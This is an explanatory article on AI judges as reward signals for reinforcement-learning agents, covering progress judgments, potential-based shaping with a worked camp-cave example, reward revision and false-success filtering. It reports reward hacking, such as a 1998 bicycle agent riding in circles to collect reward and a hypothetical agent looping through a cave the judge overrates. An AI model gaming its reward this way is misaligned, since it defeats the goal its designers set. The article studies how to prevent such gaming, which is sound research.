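Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, tested whether seven open models could tell which of two unfinished attempts had made more progress. The models were right 92.5 percent of the time on average, on household tasks in one environment and science tasks in another. They then used one model's progress judgments as an added reward to train language-model agents. Success rates were 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points higher than with a reward for the final outcome alone. The method needs one successful expert run per task to define milestones.

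Progress is a poor question for upkeep, however. Zhao and colleagues deliberately ask what the agent has accomplished, not what it is likely to accomplish next. A starving player with an iron pickaxe has made as much progress as a well-fed player with the same pickaxe. Eating doesn't move the player to a new milestone, so it earns a small penalty:

−(1 − γ) × progress

With γ = 0.99 and progress at 0.8, the penalty is 0.008 per step. Eating therefore gets the same penalty as standing still, at least until starvation makes the agent fail.

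For a survival task, a better question would be "From which state is the player more likely to finish?" This makes food and health relevant, but it also requires the judge to predict consequences. Müller and Kudenko cite an earlier comparison in which language models were unreliable at such predictions without examples. None of these studies tested whether any wording reduces a salience skew, but researchers could test this by running the same audit with each question.

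### Guiding the agent without changing the goal

Even a skewed judge can be useful if its reward speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. Careless reward shaping does change the best policy. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), quotes a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius, collecting the reward on each lap.

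The 1999 paper that Klassen's lecture explains, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell), provides a solution called potential-based shaping. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which could be the judge's score for that state. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the environment reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it enters a state with a high potential, but gives the gain back when it leaves.

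Take an invented world with three states: a camp, a cave and home. The agent starts at the camp, earns an environment reward of 1 for getting home, and then the episode ends. The judge finds the cave exciting and scores it 5, the camp 1 and home 0. With γ = 0.9, three plans have these returns:

| Plan | Environment reward only | Judge's score added directly | Judge's score as potential |
|---|---|---|---|
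| Go straight home | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Visit the cave, then go home | 0.9 | 5.9 | −0.1 |
| Go back and forth between camp and cave forever | 0 | about 31 | −1 |

If the designer adds the score directly, the best plan is to visit the cave forever, but with potential-based shaping, going straight home remains best. Entering the cave gives a reward of 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5. Going home from there gives 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4, which discounting reduces to −3.6, so the total for the detour is −0.1.

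Every return in the last column is exactly 1 lower than in the first, and 1 is the potential of the camp. This is because the discounted shaping rewards along a path from state s₀ to state s_T add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Everything in between cancels. The starting potential is the same for every plan, so it can't change their order.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states that the potential must be bounded and that, in tasks that end, the designer normally sets it to zero in every final state. If the player can die in the cave and the designer leaves the cave's potential at 5, dying there would yield a reward of 3.5, more than going straight home. Setting the potential to zero at death lowers that reward to −1.

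The shaping must also use the same γ as the agent's return. If the judge's scores change during training, the shaping reward for each transition must use the old state's score from when the agent left it and the new state's score from when the agent reached it. Alternatively, stored rewards can be recalculated using only the latest version of the scores. If an old score is mixed with one from much later, the shaping terms no longer cancel.

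Most importantly, the shaping must be added to a reward for the real task. If the judge's reward replaces the task reward, there is no original best policy to preserve. Shaping also doesn't correct a task reward that gives upkeep too little weight.

Müller and Kudenko tested potential-based shaping on seven simulated robot tasks. The small vision-language model they used chose the better image in only 48 to 75 percent of the pairs on which it expressed a preference. When they added its fitted scores directly to the task reward, agents learned worse policies on three of the five main tasks. When they used the same kind of scores as a potential, agents learned faster on all five than with the task reward alone. On the other two tasks, where the model's answers were no better than chance, shaping helped slightly.

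They also replaced the model with simulated labels of known accuracy. Even when every label was wrong, agents still learned to earn the task reward, though slowly at first. The guarantee covers only which policy is best, so an agent may still find that policy slowly or never. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms that learning speed depends on the potential. A judge that overrates caves may keep an agent exploring them for a long time before it learns that they are worth less.

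Potentials that are too large can also discourage an inexperienced agent. In the example above, going home from the cave gives an immediate reward of −4, even though it is the right move. Müller and Kudenko kept every potential below 0.9, so that reaching the goal, which was worth 1, always produced a positive reward.

A reward for messages is harder to convert into a potential-based one because it is given for events, while a potential depends on the state. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an earlier method for converting any reward, but other researchers later showed that this method could change which policy is best. They proposed gradually reducing the extra reward to zero by the end of training, which can leave the agent too little time to unlearn habits the extra reward encouraged.

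### Revising the reward after seeing the results

A designer who can measure what agents achieve can also adjust the reward in response. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) tried this with a simulated racing car. The reward was a weighted sum of four terms, including speed and a penalty for leaving the road. OpenAI's o3 chose the weights, and the researchers trained an agent. o3 then received a summary of the results, such as the success rate, average speed and how often the car left the road, and revised the weights.

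Success rose from 12.4 to 73.6 percent in one iteration in the paper's table, and from 9 to 74 percent in the abstract. It then fell to 62.0 percent before reaching 80.4 percent in the fifth round. A human expert given the same statistics started at zero and peaked at 93.6 percent, but fell to 26.0 percent after one more change.

That last change appears to have doubled the penalty for leaving the road, judging by matching figures in an example prompt. The car then ran out of time in 52 percent of episodes. If the penalty did double, the expert made the kind of mistake that a salience skew would produce, weighting a conspicuous failure so heavily that less noticeable ones became the main problem. But chance may have contributed, because the success rates of the five agents trained with these weights had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points. The paper's confidence intervals are also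 too narrow, because they treat all 250 test episodes as independent despite this variation between agents.

Each revision requires training new agents, which would take a lot of computation for long tasks. The method also depends on users choosing the right statistics. If nobody reports how often the player goes hungry, the model lacks the information that would lead it to increase the weight on meals.

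Refitting the judge to a smaller number of real results takes fewer resources. *Select-to-Act* fits a reward model to the environment reward by minimizing squared error. This bases the model's scores on the task's own reward, but if that reward is almost always zero, the fitted reward will probably be close to zero for most preparatory steps too.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to propose AI research, with rewards from another model that predicts how well each proposal would work. At intervals, the researchers carried out some proposals and used the results to recalibrate the predictor, which kept predicted rewards close to real ones as the proposals changed. On unfamiliar problems, the predictor identified the better of two proposals 61 to 69 percent of the time. One recalibration took 236 real runs, and results can correct the predictor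 only for the kinds of proposal that someone has tried.

People can supply corrections where automatic measurements are missing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start with a reward written by a person and learn a correction to add to it. They ask people whether runs by the trained agent are better than runs by a reference policy. The method changes the reward as little as possible where the reward already agrees with these preferences. Where the reward disagrees, the method first tries to lower it for the worse run rather than raise it for the better one.

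This method suits a reward that overvalues fights. It is less direct when meals get no reward, though it gradually relaxes its preference for lowering rewards. In tests on tasks known for reward hacking, it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, the comparisons came from a simulated judge with access to the true reward, and real people might also undervalue uneventful runs.

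### Filtering out false successes

Another correction is to reject rewards that are probably wrong. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards (2024)* found that vision-language rewards were often high even after researchers altered the run or its instruction so that the two no longer matched. In simulations, agents that received false rewards did worse than agents with no reward for following instructions, which suggests that a missing reward can do less damage than a false one.

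*VLAW* (2026) reports that a vision-language model too often declared a robot successful when asked for a yes or no. The researchers instead counted a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false successes in 40 hand-labeled attempts. This threshold requires almost no extra work, but 40 attempts are too few to show how it handles rare events.

A stricter threshold also rejects more real successes, and it may reject quiet ones most often because they offer less visible evidence. In Lee and colleagues' RoboReward tests, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a robot only 2 out of 5 even though it had pulled a drawer open. Designers should therefore measure missed successes separately for striking and quiet outcomes. They also need to choose the threshold on data they don't use for the final test, as *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent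 Worlds* (2026) does, because otherwise the threshold may merely fit the test cases.

### Tasks without a reliable measure

Most of these corrections need a trustworthy measure of task performance. In a household, there may be no score that shows whether an hour of cleaning was worth more than an hour of rest. Without such a score, researchers can't match outcomes by value for the audit, and they have no task reward for potential-based shaping to preserve. They can still use full captions and better questions, but they can't verify that these make the rewards more accurate.

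Designers can measure some results of household upkeep, such as whether food spoils or how often an appliance breaks down. These records take weeks to collect and omit much of what people want from a home. Human ratings cover more, provided the raters see enough of the ordinary days. If they see only a short summary, they will have the same trouble as a judge that reads captions.
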